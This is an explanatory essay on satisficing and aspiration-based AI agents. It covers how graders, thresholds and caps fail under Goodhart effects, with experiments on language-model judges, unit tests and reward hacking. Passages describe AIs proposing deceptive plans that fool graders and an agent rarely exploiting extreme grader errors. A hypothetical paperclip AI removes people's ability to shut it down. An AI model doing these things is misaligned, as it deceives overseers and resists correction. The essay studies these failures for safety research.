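Armstrong says his design isn't directly useful for anything, and claims only that it doesn't *directly* turn into a maximiser. An indirect route is fairly simple. An agent with a target of 100 diamonds could roll a ten-sided die, start a machine that makes 1,000 diamonds if it rolls a one, and otherwise do nothing. The expected number of diamonds is exactly 100. If the machine is a dangerous maximiser, the two-sided target has only reduced the chance of a disaster to 10%.

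### How an aspiration-based agent works

SatisfIA, a volunteer project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, develops working algorithms for two-sided targets, which it calls *aspirations*. In the simplest version, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal to a given number. A satisficer that only has to reach at least that number could do so by maximising, but maximising would usually make this agent overshoot its target.

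How an agent hits an expected total matters, because it could easily do so by working out how to get the highest and lowest possible totals, then choosing between these extremes with suitable probabilities. If its task were to restore the Earth's pre-industrial average temperature, it might gamble between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. SatisfIA's algorithm looks for less extreme actions at each step.

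The project illustrates the algorithm with a shopping trip. An agent at home can stay there, walk to the market, or take public transport, which has a 1 in 3 chance of arriving after the market closes. At the market it can buy one pack of three apples or two packs. The agent first works backwards from the end of the day to find the lowest and highest expected number of apples after each action. It then does the following, with each action's "local target" being the number of apples it will aim for on average after taking that action:

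1. For each action, it sets the local target as close to the current target as the action's range allows.
2. It picks one action with a local target at or below the current target, and one with a local target at or above it.
3. It chooses between them with probabilities that make the average of their local targets equal the current target. If the lower one is E₋, the higher one E₊ and the current target E, the higher one gets a probability of (E − E₋)/(E₊ − E₋). If one action matches the target exactly, the agent can simply take that one.
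4. It carries out the action and sees what happens.
5. It sets a new target at the same relative position in the range now available, and starts again.

These are the local targets at home for two overall targets:

| Action | Lowest and highest expected apples | Local target if it wants 1 apple | Local target if it wants 3 apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take public transport | 2 and 4 | 2 | 3 |
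| Walk | 3 and 6 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the agent has a target of one apple and its two candidates are staying home and taking public transport. It chooses each with probability ½, because the target is halfway between 0 and 2. Public transport gets it to the market with probability ⅔. The agent's local target for this option was 2, the bottom of the range from 2 to 4, so its new target at the market is 3, the bottom of the range from 3 to 6, and it buys one pack. The expected number of apples is ½ × ⅔ × 3 = 1, but the agent comes home with none two thirds of the time and three the rest of the time.

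If the agent's goal is three apples, it can walk and buy one pack of three. If it takes public transport instead, its local target of 3 is halfway up the range, so at the market it aims for 4.5 and buys one pack or two with equal probability. It ends up with no apples, three or six, each with a probability of one third. Both routes yield three apples on average, but only walking reliably yields exactly three.

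The project proves that the algorithm works whenever the target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals, as long as the agent predicts the probabilities of events correctly. Step 3 preserves the expected total when the agent chooses an action, and step 5 preserves it when chance decides what happens next. On the bus route, for instance, a two-in-three chance of aiming for 4.5 apples and a one-in-three chance of getting none average out to 3 apples. The proof does not protect against a bad model of the world. If the agent believes that glass copies are diamonds, it will end up with 100 pieces of glass even though its calculations are correct.

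### Targets for several things at once

Most tasks involve more than one quantity. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to any convex set of acceptable averages (a region without dents or holes). In its example, an agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent never combines apples, oranges and euros into a single score, so nobody has to decide how many oranges an apple is worth.

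The calculation starts with one more reference policy than there are quantities. With two quantities, the expected results of the three policies are the corners of a triangle, and the agent can achieve any average inside it by mixing the policies. At each step, the agent shifts the set of acceptable averages, and shrinks it if necessary, so that it fits inside the triangle for the next situation. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations and only polynomially with the number of quantities. An agent couldn't examine every complete policy one by one, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations.

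### Choosing among the policies that hit the target

Usually only one policy, or a few very similar ones, will maximise a quantity, but many will hit a modest target. Heitzig wants the agent to use this freedom to favour safe policies rather than pick one uniformly at random, because unsafe ways of hitting the target might not be rare. For this reason he also doubts that Turner's argument about satisficers and power applies to his agents.

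Finding a good measure of safety is difficult even in a toy problem. In another of SatisfIA's examples, an agent has a week to end up with fourteen apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. The project tried two simple measures for avoiding extremes:

- One keeps the remaining target near the middle of what is still achievable. The agent harvests six apples, the maximum, on each of the first two days.
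- The other keeps each day's harvest away from the extremes. The agent harvests nothing for four days, two apples on the fifth, and then has to harvest six on each of the last two.

Adding the measures together still gives a harvest of six on the first day. According to the project, this happens because both measures look only one step ahead. It proposes more far-sighted ones, such as how much disorder the agent could cause if it tried. Heitzig's team is also investigating measures of the agent's power. Counting all the situations the agent could reach may be impossible, so the team is looking for approximations.

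These measures could reintroduce the original problem, since an agent that minimises a flawed safety measure will exploit its flaws. SatisfIA therefore recommends against strict minimisation. Its agents would choose safer-looking actions more often but keep some randomness. The project also suggests replacing an exact target with a range, because hitting a number exactly may require unusually precise and potentially dangerous behaviour.

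None of this prevents the agent from getting another system to maximise on its behalf. SatisfIA says that a rule against causing maximisation by others might be needed, but leaves it outside the project's scope. The problem that Yudkowsky and Armstrong found in satisficers therefore remains open for these agents too.

### When a modest goal is still a threat

A critic of Heitzig's approach argued that the problem is conflicting goals, not maximisation. An AI that wants only a few trillion paperclips may still expect people to shut it down when they learn of its plans. The surest way to get its paperclips might then be to remove people's ability to interfere.

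An agent with a target for the expected number of paperclips gains nothing from certainty. If its target is an average of one trillion and it has a 10% chance of being shut down before it starts, it can plan to make 1.11 trillion and accept the risk, so it doesn't need to disable anyone who might shut it down. But the target doesn't forbid disabling people, and if the target is close to the most the agent could possibly make, the agent may have no other way to reach it.

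Heitzig accepts that conflicting goals are a severe problem. He thinks an AI's goals come, directly or indirectly, from tasks that people give it, so the conflicts are ultimately between people. He argues that the AI should refuse a task such as making a trillion paperclips because it would probably interfere with what other people want. For the most powerful systems, he suggests that a human jury might have to approve each plan. He expects such a jury to reject almost every goal that involves maximising, so he wants to know how an AI could safely pursue goals that don't. He considers aspirations a possible ingredient of safety, not a complete plan.

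This answer depends heavily on whatever recognises a harmful task. A jury that approves plans is a grader and can make the same kinds of mistakes as other graders. Heitzig's design should put less pressure on the jury than a maximising actor would, because the agent isn't searching for the plan the jury likes best. But the design still relies on the jury to notice when an ordinary-looking plan would hurt people.

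### Do language models keep to a target?

SatisfIA assumes that designers write the decision algorithm themselves and don't let it emerge from training. Agents based on language models usually work differently, with a person describing the goal in words and the trained model choosing the actions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether two such models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep to limited goals over ten runs of 100 steps. The models received the current numbers and a reward at every step, along with a history of earlier steps. There were four tasks:

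- harvest a resource that regrows more slowly when little of it is left
- keep one level near a target despite random changes
- keep two independent levels near their targets
- divide a limited harvest between two goods, where each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before.

Both models largely kept a single level near its target. With two levels, they often did well at first and then let one rise far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini's second level was 301 units above its target of 100 after step 30, so the model should have waited for it to fall. Instead it added 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time. In the task with two goods, both models sometimes gave up on one good completely.

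These are the final results of some of the runs that the paper presents:

| Task | Model | Result after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels with targets of 100 | GPT-4o mini | 3 and 10,978 above target |
| Two levels with targets of 100 | GPT-4o mini, another run | 5 and 227 above target |
| Two goods | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Totals of 1,076 and 154 |
| Two goods, with a hint to balance them | GPT-4o mini | Totals of 125 and 1,105 |
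| Two goods, with a hint to balance them | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Totals of 659 and 571 |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs to illustrate types of failure and don't report how often each type occurred, so the table can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta say in a separate post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that some runs succeeded to the end, but that a model usually didn't recover once it had gone wrong. The hint notably improved performance but didn't eliminate the failures. Both models date from 2024 and were small for their time, so newer ones may do much better.

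The paper compares these failures to those of a runaway maximiser, but the five-unit increases in consumption look more like someone continuing a number sequence. A system maximising the second level would have had no reason to go up by five units at a time. GPT-4o mini also seemed to continue a sequence when it divided its ten units between the two goods, going 5–5, 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10, then repeating 0–10 until the end. In the harvesting task it fell into a cycle of 2, 3 and 4 units while the resource stayed at its maximum.

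Pihlakas and Kuriakose list this kind of self-imitation as one possible cause, alongside a learned tendency to maximise and training that adds different rewards together. They say their results describe behaviour and don't establish a mechanism. The tasks don't strictly require the history of earlier steps, so running them without it would be a good test of the self-imitation explanation. If the models were copying themselves, most of the runaway behaviour should disappear.

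Whatever the cause, the runs show that an agent can understand a limited goal, pursue it correctly for dozens of steps and then overshoot it enormously. A few lines of ordinary code could have kept both levels near their targets by topping up whichever was low and otherwise waiting. This lends some support to SatisfIA's approach of writing the decision rule by hand, at least for tasks simple enough to allow it.

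Three Laws, the research group behind BioBlue, published an agenda in December 2025 for changing the training instead. The group proposes training models on concave utility functions, under which each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last, so neglecting one good for another would be a poor strategy. But a model trained this way might still maximise its utility, and if the failures come from copying earlier actions, a different utility function may not prevent them.

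## How the harmful share depends on the threshold and the top mark

Armstrong expects dangerous plans to be rare among those that pass, while Turner and Baker expect many. The harmful share depends on how many of the actor's proposals are harmful and how much more often good plans pass than harmful ones. A threshold or a cap can change only how often plans pass.

### The formula for the harmful share

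As before, let b be the fraction of proposed plans that are harmful, and count all other plans as good for now. Let T be the fraction of good plans that pass and F the fraction of harmful plans that pass. If the system picks passing plans as often as the actor proposes them, Bayes' rule gives

harmful share = bF / (bF + (1 − b)T).

Suppose a grader passes 50% of good plans and 5% of harmful ones. The harmful share of the plans that pass is 1.1% if 10% of proposals are harmful, 47% if 90% are, and 91% if 99% are. Two people who agree about the grader could therefore still disagree about satisficing, because they imagine actors that propose harmful plans at different rates.

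The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The ratio of harmful to good plans among those that pass is the ratio among all proposals multiplied by F/T. This grader has an F/T of one tenth, so it cuts the odds of harm by a factor of ten. If 99% of proposals are harmful and designers want only 1% of the plans that pass to be harmful, good plans have to pass about 9,800 times as often as harmful ones.

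### Raising the threshold

A higher threshold lowers both T and F. It reduces the harmful share only if F falls by a larger factor than T, and whether it does can change as the threshold rises.

Suppose half the proposals are good and half are harmful. Ratings in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 2 for good proposals and 0 for harmful ones. In the last column, one harmful proposal in 1,000 deceives the grader completely and passes any threshold.

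| Threshold | Good plans that pass | Harmful share, no deceptive plans | Harmful share, some deceptive plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 0.13% | 0.02% | 43% |
| 6 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 97% |

Up to a threshold of 2, the deceptive plans make almost no difference. Above 3, raising the threshold mostly removes good plans, and by 6 nearly all the remaining plans are deceptive. Someone who tested only thresholds of 1 and 2 could not tell which column applied to their case.

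*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for language models that resample an answer until its score passes a threshold. Whatever accuracy is measured up to a given threshold, accuracy could still fall to 0 or rise to 100% at higher ones. If a higher score is always at least as good a sign of correctness as a lower one, raising the threshold can't reduce accuracy, but designers still can't tell from results at lower thresholds whether accuracy will level off or become perfect. In an experiment on one GSM8K question, two graders gave similar accuracy with little resampling and very different accuracy with a lot.

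As the threshold keeps rising, only the very top of the scale matters in the limit. If a good plan is s times as likely as a harmful one to pass there, the harmful share approaches b / (b + (1 − b)s), where b is the harmful share of all proposals. Dorner and colleagues also prove that best of n approaches the same accuracy as n grows. An extremely high threshold on an open-ended scale therefore protects little more than maximising does. To find out whether a threshold is safe, designers have to examine plans that reach it.

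### True value plus random error

Plans differ in how good or bad they are, so it also helps to treat true value as a number. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, models a rating U as true value V plus an error X that is independent of V. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Thomas and Kwa ask what happens to the average true value of the passing plans,

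E[V | V + X ≥ t],

as the threshold t rises. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the full proofs and note that this calculation could describe a satisficing agent that takes random acceptable actions.

Suppose V and X are both normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold of 4, about one plan in 430 passes. These plans have an average rating of 4.4, of which about 2.2 is true value and 2.2 is the grader's error. They are overrated, but still far better than a typical proposal. Raising the threshold to 6 increases the average true value to about 3.2.

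More generally, if true value has no upper limit and large errors become rare faster than any exponential function, raising the threshold increases the average true value without limit. A stricter threshold is then better, and so is maximising, despite the optimizer's curse.

### Errors with a heavy tail

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential function. With a standard normal error, fewer than one in 100 of the errors above 4 are also above 5. For comparison, take an error with the probability density

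(2/π) / (1 + x²)².

It also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but a large error could easily be much larger. About 53% of its errors above 4 are also above 5.

With normally distributed true values, the two kinds of error give these results:

| Threshold | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
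| 4 | 2.21 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 3.15 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 10.05 | 0.15 |

At a threshold of 2, the heavy-tailed grader does slightly better. At higher thresholds its results get worse and eventually return to 0, the average for all proposals. A proposal could get a rating of 10 because its true value is 10, or because its true value is ordinary and the error is about 10. Both are rare, but with a heavy tail the large error is far more likely.

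The table also follows from a short formula. When true value is standard normal, the average true value of passing plans equals

f(t) / P(U ≥ t),

where f is the probability density of the ratings. This is the rate at which passing plans drop out as the threshold rises. With normal error, the rate keeps increasing. With this heavy-tailed error, it falls roughly as 3/t, which gives 0.3 at a threshold of 10 and 0.15 at 20.

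Kwa and colleagues call the return to the average *catastrophic Goodhart*. They prove that it happens if the error's distribution belongs to a class slightly narrower than the heavy-tailed distributions and has a sufficiently heavier tail than that of true value. If true value has the much heavier tail, a very high rating usually indicates a very good plan. If the tails are equally heavy, a very high rating comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error, and the two cases are equally likely.

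A threshold can thus be too high even when errors are completely random. But if the error is independent of true value, a better plan is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one, so the harmful share of passing plans can't exceed b. Suppose the harmful plans are those with a true value below −2, which make up 2.3% of proposals. With the heavy-tailed error and a threshold of 20, they make up about 1.6% of passing plans, and higher thresholds move that share back towards 2.3%. With independent errors, most passing plans can be harmful only if most of the actor's proposals are harmful.

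### When harmful plans get the largest errors

Turner and Baker worry about plans that score well because they deceive the grader, and the grader's errors on those plans are not independent of harm. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post made this objection to the model. An expert can usually form a sound opinion of a research proposal by reading it, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer didn't expect the effect of such manipulation to behave anything like independent random noise.

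Thomas and Kwa listed independence as one of two strong assumptions that fail in real life. They expect complicated plans to have larger effects and to be harder to grade, which would make both value and error more variable. Some very good plans might be easier to grade, though. For example, a computer can efficiently check a formal mathematical proof.

If the error depends on true value, the passing plans can be worse than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the damage can be unlimited when the worst outcomes have the heaviest-tailed errors, because selecting for extreme ratings then favours those outcomes. The last column of the first table shows a simple case in which some harmful plans get an enormous error and good plans never do.

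Even errors that average zero at every level of true value can make a high threshold select mediocre plans. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is standard normal. Plans with a true value between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and the grader rates all other plans perfectly. If every plan had that error, the average true value of passing plans would rise without limit as the threshold rose, reaching about 2.1 at a threshold of 10. But because the grader rates the best plans perfectly, a plan rated 10 is almost certainly a mediocre one with a large error.

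As the threshold rises, the average true value in this example approaches 1, not 0 as the paper says, because mediocre plans with true values near 1 need the smallest errors to pass. The correction doesn't change the strange result that grading the best plans more accurately makes a very high threshold much less useful, because those plans no longer get the lucky errors that would let them compete.

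In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) reach the more reassuring conclusion that dependence between the goal and the error doesn't change the nature of the effect when both have light tails. That can't hold for every kind of dependence if we care about average true value, since value and error both have light tails in the example above. Light tails are reassuring only if we also have evidence about which plans get the errors.

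### Do real graders have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the ratings of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a version of Llama. The ratings mostly looked close to normally distributed. Starling's ratings of random text were ambiguous, but random text is the less realistic test. A search for text with unusually high ratings found only modest gains, from text that the language model would almost never produce.

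This evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured ratings rather than errors and could search only a tiny part of the possible texts. If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, stronger selection should also keep improving the results, but earlier experiments with reward models found that true quality eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on quality. If so, the shape of the tail matters less than whether bad answers get the biggest errors.

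### Cutting off the top of the scale

A designer who doesn't trust extreme ratings can replace every rating above a cap c with c:

capped rating = the smaller of G(p) and c.

All plans originally rated c or more now tie. A system that maximises the capped rating and breaks ties at random therefore chooses from the same set of passing plans as a satisficer with a threshold of c. The two systems differ only if none of the plans they examine reaches c. In that case, the maximiser takes the highest-rated plan it has examined, while the satisficer keeps looking.

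*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the corresponding result for any grader with a limited set of marks. As the system examines more plans, breaking ties at random, its chance of choosing a good one approaches the fraction of good plans among those with the highest mark in use. Examining more plans doesn't change that fraction.

In the first table's example with deceptive plans, an uncapped maximiser that examines 10,000 plans has a 99% chance of finding a deceptive one, and it executes any that it finds. With a cap of 3, its harmful share is 1.5%. About 8% of proposals reach the cap, so even 100 proposals will almost certainly include one that does.

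With a cap, the deceptive plans still get the top mark, but they no longer score higher than the good plans that reach it. A lower cap lets more good plans reach the top mark, which makes the deceptive ones a smaller share of the top-scoring plans, but it also lets in more of the ordinary harmful plans. In this example, the harmful share is lowest with a cap a little above 3, and it is 43% with a cap of 5.

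This works well because only one harmful plan in 1,000 deceives the grader. If one in ten did, the harmful share would be above 18% whatever the cap. A cap therefore can't help much if Turner and Baker are right.

A cap also has a drawback when high ratings are trustworthy. In the table for normal and heavy-tailed errors, a cap of 2 keeps the average true value at 1.37 under heavy-tailed error, however many plans the system examines, while an uncapped maximiser's average would fall towards 0. Under normal error, the same cap keeps the average at 1.32, so the system misses all the gains from stricter selection.

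Kwa and colleagues mention an AI that trades shares. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a few huge gains and losses can matter more than everything else. If designers clip the rewards, the AI has no incentive to account for the size of those gains and losses. Here the extreme values are real, so removing them introduces an error.

Designers must cap each rating as well as the average. Suppose an agent tries to get an average rating of 100 and gains nothing from a higher average. It could behave normally almost all the time but, one time in 10,000, execute a fake plan that the grader rates at 1,000,000, which is enough to bring the average to 100. If no single rating could exceed 200, the same behavior would add only 0.02. Kwa and colleagues argue similarly that if designers bound only the average reward when training with a KL penalty, an agent can do almost as well as possible by rarely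 exploiting extreme errors. It would stay very close to the original model, with no real improvement in value.

### Squashing the scale

Another way to keep ratings between 0 and 1 is to squash them with a function that always increases but never reaches 1, commonly the sigmoid 1 / (1 + e^(−r)), where r is the original rating. This doesn't change which plan has the highest rating, so a maximiser will still choose that plan, even if its lead shrinks from a million points to a tiny fraction of a point.

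In the story of the boy and his mother, good plans got ratings of 8 or 9 and the blackboard plan got 10 million. The sigmoid turns 8 into about 0.9997, 9 into about 0.9999, and 10 million into a number even closer to 1. If the grader rounds to three decimal places, all these plans get 1.000 and tie, as they would on a capped scale.

This can happen by accident. With 64-bit numbers, the sigmoid formula gives exactly 1 for any rating above about 37. With 32-bit numbers, which are common in machine learning, the limit is about 17. A designer who thinks a system is maximising may therefore have built a satisficer whose threshold depends on the number format.

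Squashing has a larger effect when the grader rates outcomes and the system averages those ratings. Squashing can then move a safe plan above a gamble that previously ranked higher, as the capped utility function did with the gamble on 1,000 diamonds.

### Ties in real graders

Developers often use language models as graders and ask for a whole number, such as a mark out of 10, which produces many ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a language-model judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairwise comparisons. Choosing the answer it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice.

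Most of the lost information was recoverable. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare the answers directly raised the figure from about 21% to 61%, so the ties did not show that the answers were equally good. A finer scale can also help. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that going from 9 possible scores to 99 drastically reduced ties for most of the scoring methods it tested.

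*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) covers a task in which a model converts pictures of tables into text. The judge gave the same score to 49% of pairs of different outputs on one dataset and 38% on another. Many pairs tied even though their outputs clearly differed in accuracy. For each of 40 tables, the researchers selected the output the judge scored highest out of eight. These selections were no better than random choices, whether ties went to the earliest output, the latest or a random one.

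Some judges give mostly high scores. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compares language models that marked solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. Two models used most of the scale, but two others gave scores heavily concentrated near 10. A system that uses such a judge gets a large passing set even if its designers did not want one.

Ties between good plans are harmless for a satisficer, and even desirable. But coarse scores also create ties between good and bad plans that the judge could have told apart. The ideal bounded-output grader would use a fine scale wherever its judgement is reliable, and stop distinguishing between plans only above the point where higher ratings no longer indicate better plans.

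### Caps during training

Designers can also use a capped rating as the reward when they train a model. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with several kinds of reward. With uncapped rewards, the scores kept rising while the answers got worse. A lower fixed cap reduced this problem.

Fu and colleagues then compared ways of rescaling the reward. These are some of the results after one round of training. A larger language model compared the new answers with the old ones, correcting for length, and a win rate of 50% would mean that it rated them equally good.

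| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Original, without a limit | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the average | 0.0% |
| Rescaled using the lowest and highest rewards so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the lead over a reference answer | 70.8% |

Clipping failed completely, and the answers became more than three times as long as the starting model's. A likely reason is that the clipping limits followed the average reward. As the model learned to get higher rewards, the ceiling rose too, so the model could always gain by exploiting the grader further. The fixed ceiling avoided this problem, which Simon's adjustable aspiration level would also create.

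The other results don't show that a limit helps by creating ties at the top. Rescaling by the lowest and highest rewards keeps answers in the same order, yet it worked nearly as well as the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to steadier training, because very large rewards disrupt the part of the training system that predicts future reward. The sigmoid helped less with a training method that doesn't rely on such predictions. Smaller rewards also increase the relative weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model, which may explain some of the improvement.

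### Pass or fail

The simplest bounded scale has two marks, pass and fail. A pass/fail grader such as a fixed set of software tests has one value of T and one of F, so designers can't adjust its threshold to suit a new actor. One of Iyengar's comparisons used 19 reward models to grade wrong answers from a stronger and a weaker language model. With a fixed threshold, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each language model's correct answers passed, this was true under only 9.

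Using a majority vote of several graders instead can increase the harmful share. Suppose half of the proposed plans are harmful, and each grader independently passes a good plan 90% of the time and a harmful one 60% of the time. With one grader, 40% of the plans that pass are harmful. With a very large panel, almost every plan of either kind wins the vote, so the harmful share rises to about 50%.

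Iyengar proves that extra votes increase the harmful share if and only if they multiply F by a larger factor than T. In the example, the panel multiplies F by 1.67 and T by only 1.11. In Iyengar's data, when a majority of nine replaced a single judge, the fraction of accepted answers that were wrong rose on 61% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test, and fell on 86% of the problems in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

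The same invented graders do much better if the panel has to be unanimous. Nine independent graders would all pass a good plan 39% of the time and a harmful one 1% of the time, which gives a harmful share of about 2.5%. But this works only if the graders make different mistakes. A plan that exploits a fault they all share will pass every time, while each additional grader rejects a few more good plans, which is the same drawback as raising the threshold too far.

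### A grader that accepts one exact plan

No deceptive plan can fool a grader that gives 1 to a single, exactly specified plan and 0 to everything else. If that plan is safe, F and the harmful share are both zero, even if almost every proposal is harmful. Turner and Baker's suspicion that many bad plans would get the top mark therefore can't be true of every bounded-output grader.

A commenter raised this case against Turner, who had argued that it is risky to let an actor search for plans that a simulated, idealised humanity would rate highly. Turner thought it would be safer to compute which program a wise and altruistic humanity would recommend, run it and then shut down. The commenter replied that the simulated people could work out the program themselves, then give 1 to the plan "run this program, then shut down" and 0 to any other text. This grading only compares two texts, so it leaves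 the actor nothing to exploit.

Turner called this a good point and accepted that the argument seemed to work if the graders needed only to compare texts. But he doubted that this would be enough, because the graders might also have to understand the actor's internal state to make sure that a plan claiming to run the safe program doesn't run a dangerous one written in another programming language. The simulated people must also not be exposed to the plan in any other way before comparing it. So Turner still tentatively preferred to compute the program directly.

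The exact-match grader is safe because it only checks whether a plan matches a safe one the designers already have, which also makes it nearly useless. If the plan is 10,000 bits long, an actor that guesses at random will need about 2^10,000 attempts to produce it, and even a perfect actor can only return a plan the designers could have executed themselves.

Designers can recover some usefulness by accepting more plans. For example, a grader could accept any plan to buy a diamond from one of 20 approved jewellers for less than a set price, which would leave the actor to find the best offer. But the designers have to check each freedom they allow for possible harm, and this soon becomes impossible when the plan is to build a new kind of factory.

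A proof checker does much better. It can accept a proof nobody has seen before and almost never accepts a false one, because mathematicians have defined exactly what counts as a valid step. Nobody has a comparable definition of a plan that makes diamonds without hurting anyone, so a grader for ambitious plans has to predict their consequences. Some harmful plans will get the top mark because those predictions are wrong.

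## How often top-rated work is bad in practice

Researchers have measured how often computer programs, exam answers and chatbot replies pass a grader but turn out to be wrong or dishonest. That share ranges from under a tenth to nearly all, depending on the grader and where the work came from. Nobody has measured how many top-rated plans for ambitious projects are catastrophic.

These figures measure how much more often real graders pass good work than bad, and how this changes when the actor becomes more capable or trains against the grader. They aren't the probability of a disaster, because bad work here includes programs that crash when given an empty list and, in one study, programs written in poor style.

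### Unit tests as the grader

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied language models that keep writing programs until one passes every unit test. A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and checks the output. Each model wrote at least 200 programs for every task in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and 50 for every task in MBPP, a similar set. The original tests acted as the grader, and much larger sets of tests then showed which passing programs were correct.

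The share of passing programs that were wrong was larger for weaker models, and extra attempts can't make up for this. If 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, it will never be right more than 80% of the time, even with unlimited attempts, so it can't match a strong model that is right 85% of the time on its first try. Several models in the study could not match GPT-4o's first-try accuracy for this reason.

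The researchers examined ten of the wrong programs by hand. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Others failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. These look like ordinary mistakes that the tests happened to miss. A few may not be mistakes, since some exercises don't specify what a program should do with unusual inputs.

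The faults were also concentrated in certain tasks. More than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks in the analysis. These tasks largely explain the gap between weak and strong models. A grader can therefore be nearly useless on some tasks even when few passing programs are wrong on average.

### Why a long search is a warning

In the worked example of the first-passing rule, the risk stayed at about 1% however many plans the system had to examine. This holds for a single task with fixed rates of good and harmful plans. But across many tasks, Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts are mostly on hard tasks, where more of the passing programs are wrong.

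Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. On an easy task, each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct and a 1% chance of being wrong but passing. On a hard task, the chances are 0.1% and 1%. The probability that a passing program is wrong then depends on when it turned up:

| Attempt on which a program first passes | Probability that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 5 | 25% |
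| 6 | 39% |
| 11 | 87% |

The grader is equally strict throughout, but after ten failures the task is almost certainly hard, and on hard tasks 91% of passing programs are wrong.

How many attempts to allow depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If it does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, using a passing program is worthwhile only if the chance that it is wrong is below 1/(1 + c). With c = 4 the limit is 20%, so in the example the system should give up after four attempts. Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best number of attempts for four models on HumanEval, ignoring the expense of the attempts themselves. With c = 4, it was five or fewer for every model, and when c was high enough, it was zero.

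The rise was steep for some models and gradual for others, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. Still, the result matters for satisficing. If designers don't know how common good plans are, a plan found after a very long search deserves less trust than one found immediately, even if they have the same rating.

### Stronger models make more convincing mistakes

In the formula for the harmful share, F is the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, which is different from the share of passing programs that are wrong. Iyengar measured F with programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released. Across 17 models on HumanEval, wrong programs from stronger models were more likely to pass. F rose almost perfectly in step with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

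Passing work from stronger models can still be wrong less often, because these models make fewer mistakes in total. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 85% of the time, and correct programs always pass. With the measured values of F, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's.

That compensation is almost automatic in programming, where a more capable AI is one that writes fewer wrong programs. But a more capable AI could propose just as many harmful plans as a weaker one. If half of all proposals are harmful in both cases, raising F from 1.5% to 31% raises the harmful share of top-rated proposals from 1.5% to 24%. Programming tests could therefore make capable AIs look safer than they are.

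### Language models as judges

Unit tests aren't available for most work, so developers often ask another language model whether an answer is correct. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight such judges on answers, mostly from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to the mathematics problems in MATH-500. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. A pass therefore cuts the odds that an answer is wrong by a factor of only about 1.8, compared with about 9,800 in the earlier example with mostly harmful proposals.

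A system that picks at random among the answers that one randomly chosen judge accepts will be wrong on about 28% of MATH-500 questions and 43% of GPQA science questions, even with unlimited attempts. Requiring a majority of nine judge calls to accept an answer leaves the MATH-500 figure unchanged and lowers the GPQA figure to 36%. These figures are averages over questions, and a question that the model never answers correctly counts as 100% wrong however good the judge is.

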